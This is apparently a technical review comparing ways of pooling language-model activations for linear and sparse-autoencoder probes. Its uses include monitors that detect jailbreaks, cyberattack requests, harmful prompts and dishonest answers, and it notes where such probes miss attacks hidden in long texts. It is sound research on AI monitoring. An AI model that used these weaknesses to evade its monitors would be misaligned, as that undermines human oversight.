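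The disagreement between studies is hard to resolve from their published results. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues compare Kantamneni and colleagues' results with a study by Gallifant and colleagues that was more favorable to SAEs but whose baselines used only the last token. Both studies examined pooling, so whether a study examined it can't by itself explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for experiments that use the same model, data and method of selecting features, and that give raw-activation probes the same labels and tuning budget as SAE probes. Until then, they recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe if the property is known in advance. An SAE is more attractive if many questions can reuse its dictionary or if nobody knows yet what to look for.

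### Mean, last token or learned weights?

The broadest comparison of pooling rules is *PoolBench*, published in August 2026. It tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Most texts were 300 to 500 tokens long. For each rule, a logistic regression classified texts by whether they expressed the concept.

| Rule | Average AUROC |
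|---|---|
| Average of four segment means | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| One random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Elementwise maximum | 0.748 |

The first rule scores highest on the benchmark, 0.01 above the mean, but the two rules are almost the same. The first rule splits the text into four equal segments, averages each one, and averages the results. For 400 tokens, this is exactly the mean. For 401, the last segment is slightly shorter, which changes each token's weight by at most about 2%. The rule differs noticeably from the mean only in very short texts, which the benchmark uses for two concepts, toxicity and deference. Scores on those two would each have to rise by about 0.08 to produce the whole 0.01 gap. Otherwise the gap must come from chance or implementation details, and the similar gap between the mean and the last token may be no more meaningful.

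Probes for the hardest concepts (causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality) had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which is below the chance level of 0.5, although *PoolBench* describes them as near chance. These probes tended to rank negative examples above positive ones, probably because the negative examples for these concepts are rewritten copies of the positive ones. If a passage about fishing quotas is a positive training example and its rewritten copy is in the test set, a probe that has learned to recognize the topic will give the copy the wrong label. A pooling rule that captures topics well could therefore score lower.

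The differences were larger for concepts of medium difficulty, where the segment rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token. The method for turning pooled vectors into a concept direction mattered even more. Averaged over all rules and concepts, the difference of class means scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731 and RepE 0.591.

EleutherAI compared attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, with mean and last-token pooling in Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. On a collection of datasets that included news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts, mean pooling was generally more accurate than last-token pooling. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on these datasets, while those with one head had mixed results. On datasets from Gurnee and colleagues' sparse-probing study, last-token pooling was more accurate than mean pooling, and attention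 probes weren't clearly better than last-token pooling. An attention probe can imitate last-token pooling by putting all its weight on the last token, but training may not find that solution.

The optimizer accounts for part of the attention probes' advantage over mean probes. Mean probes did better with LBFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the loss, than with AdamW. The eight-head attention probes always beat mean probes trained with AdamW, but only usually beat those trained with LBFGS. A study that trained every probe with AdamW would have overstated the value of attention.

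#### Combining layers as well as tokens

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, pooled activations over tokens and layers in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Their simplest probe takes the mean or elementwise maximum over tokens in each layer, then does the same over layers. The second probe learns a weight for each token and each layer, and the third adds a multi-head self-attention module. The table shows F1 scores for harmful prompts and accuracy for sentiment and emotion, in percent.

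| Task | Fixed pooling | Learned weights | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 73.53 | 80.49 | 84.51 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.84 | 85.98 | 88.55 |
| Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | 53.33 | 64.81 | 72.88 |
| IMDB reviews | 94.07 | 95.05 | 95.15 |
| Six-way or similar emotion labels | 69.18 | 84.58 | 87.68 |

The ranking is the same on every task, but the probes also differ in size. For a two-class task, a probe with fixed pooling has about 3,000 trained parameters, one with learned weights has about 100,000, and one with self-attention has 35 million.

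The gains may also come more from choosing layers than from choosing tokens. The second probe applies tanh to each token's score, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then applies softmax. One token can therefore get at most about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of another. In a text of 500 tokens, a single token can get at most 1.5% of the total weight, but one of 29 layers can get up to 21%. So this probe can't single out one informative word in a long text, though it can largely ignore unhelpful layers. Separating the two effects would require a probe that learns weights for only tokens or only layers.

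#### Tokens the model writes itself

Most of the results so far concern text that a model reads, but Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) studied text that a model generates in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions and recorded its final-layer activations over 128 generated tokens. They then checked whether captions with similar pooled vectors belonged to images that were similar according to a separate vision model.

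The alignment score averages 0 for unrelated sets of vectors and is 1 for a perfect match. The mean over generated tokens scored 0.411, the elementwise maximum 0.351, attention pooling 0.293 and the best single position 0.291. The mean over prompt tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single prompt tokens near the end. This may be because early prompt tokens can't draw on later ones, while every generated token can draw on the whole caption.

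These scores measure whether similar inputs have similar vectors, not how well a probe can detect one property. A probe can ignore thousands of irrelevant directions that would lower an alignment score. The attention weights also seem to come from the language model, so their low score isn't evidence against attention probes, which learn their weights from labels.

### Long inputs and rare examples

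The ranking changes when a short signal sits in a very long text. Kramár and colleagues compared probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini, using a weighted error. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

| Method | Weighted error | Known jailbreaks missed |
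|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 70.48% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 2.40% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 3.33% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 2.64% | 2.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 2.04% | 8.74% |

The attention probe's main weakness was missing attacks hidden in long texts. Training on long inputs reduced the share it missed to only 1.34%, but took 22 times the resources. A probe that takes the maximum of rolling averages had nearly the same weighted error after training only on short prompts. The choice of design mattered far more than the random start. In typical runs, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the linear mean probe 6.4%, while choosing the best of 100 random starts lowered the error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

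Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes were very accurate when training and test texts came from the same source. McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations and found that attention did at least as well as the others, while using only the last token did worst.

If positive examples are scarce, a flexible probe may have too little to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B, using as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, adding many negative examples instead of keeping the classes balanced raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Attention probes had lower AUROCs with the unbalanced data, but their training settings were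 fixed, so better tuning might have helped. The advantage of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over from emails to text messages.

Tillman and Mossing needed fewer labels when they added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token. The model has to gather the relevant information there to answer. This "prompted probing" generally needed the fewest examples, and it generalized to other languages and conversation formats at least as well as ordinary last-token probes. Max-pooled SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in two of four such tests. The drawback of prompted probing is that the model has to process the text again.

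### Which maximum did each study take?

Results for "max-pooling" can look contradictory because the term covers both the elementwise maximum and the maximum of scores.

| Study | What it maximized | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Each raw coordinate; each SAE latent | Poor for raw coordinates, helpful for latents |
| Tillman and Mossing | Each raw coordinate; each latent or pre-activation | Harmful for raw coordinates, helpful for latents except on sentiment |
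| *PoolBench* | Each raw coordinate | 0.022 AUROC below the mean |
| Wang and colleagues | Each raw coordinate | Below the mean, above any single token |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | Each raw coordinate | No separate test score, because tuning chose between mean and maximum |
| Kramár and colleagues | Scores of tokens or windows | Good on long texts with rolling averages, many false alarms with some other versions |
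| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Unclear | No separate average in the text |

Tyagi and Heimersheim's formula looks like an elementwise maximum, but their appendix describes selecting a "max token" without explaining how.

The elementwise maximum of raw coordinates was never the best pooling rule in a direct comparison. It still did better than using any single token in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because they limited extreme coordinate values before comparing vectors. That step depends on the native axes and keeps a few huge coordinates from dominating the comparisons under every pooling rule.

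### Why the rankings disagree

The position of the signal in the text probably explains the largest reversals. A short film review often ends with its verdict, and the last token can summarize what came before. *PoolBench* cut most of its texts to a fixed range of lengths, so many may stop mid-argument, where the last token has no advantage over any other. This would explain why one random token did as well as the last. In Tillman and Mossing's data, the last token came at the end of a whole chat prompt, and averaging normalized vectors over the passage did substantially worse than using that token.

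Tuning can matter as much as the pooling rule. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried around 100 settings per dataset, and on ToxicChat the area under the precision-recall curve for their simpler probes ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9, depending mainly on the learning rate. A comparison with one setting per probe could have produced almost any ranking. Self-attention was less sensitive to the settings, which helps in practice but makes an untuned comparison unfair to the simpler probes.

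The type of penalty seems less important. Tillman and Mossing used an L1 penalty for SAE latents and an L2 penalty for raw activations, but saw no difference in performance when they varied this choice. This is mild evidence that sparse probes don't benefit much from the SAE's axes, at least once researchers have selected the most relevant latents.

### Accurate probes can rely on the wrong thing

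High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found the intended property. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. One latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers checked which tokens in other texts gave a probe on raw activations its highest scores, and found that it had picked up the same clue.

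Wrong labels can also lower a probe's measured accuracy. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. On those disputed sentences, a probe on one SAE latent matched the majority vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn matched it more often than a probe on raw activations. But all three probes had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the one-latent probe must have done worse than the others on the undisputed sentences. It may have fit fewer of the labeling errors because it had so few parameters.

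Even a probe that detects the right property may use a direction that has no effect on the model's behavior. *PoolBench* tested this by adding concept directions to the activations and measuring whether the concept then appeared more in the model's text. A rule based on the attention heads that best detected each concept came second in detection, but its effect on the text was near or below zero in Llama and Gemma. Most effects were small for every rule, and the differences between rules were barely larger than the noise, so the results are weak evidence about which rule is best for steering. They do show that we can't infer steering ability from detection scores.

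Interventions on SAE latents have an additional problem, because replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, D the dictionary, and z and z′ the latents before and after the edit. If z′ equals z, the activation stays exactly the same. Comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in another direction then tests whether the model responds to this particular direction, though not whether it normally uses it.

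### Choosing a probe

These results suggest a different starting point for each common situation:

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Known property and plenty of labels | Logistic regression on raw activations with an L2 penalty, using both the mean and the last token, then an attention probe with several heads |
| Few labels, but enough computing power to process each text again | A question about the property after the text, with a linear probe on the last token |
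| Few positive examples and many negative ones | A simple linear probe trained on all the negatives, with extra weight on the positives |
| A short signal in a very long text | The maximum of average scores over short windows, or an attention probe trained on long texts |
| A need to see what the probe responds to, or many properties to study in one model | Max-pooled SAE latents, with an attention probe on raw activations as the baseline |

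When two options have similar accuracy, it makes sense to tune both equally and compare them on validation texts that match the intended use in length and source. The elementwise maximum is worth trying for SAE latents and MLP neurons, but the mean is a better default for residual-stream coordinates.
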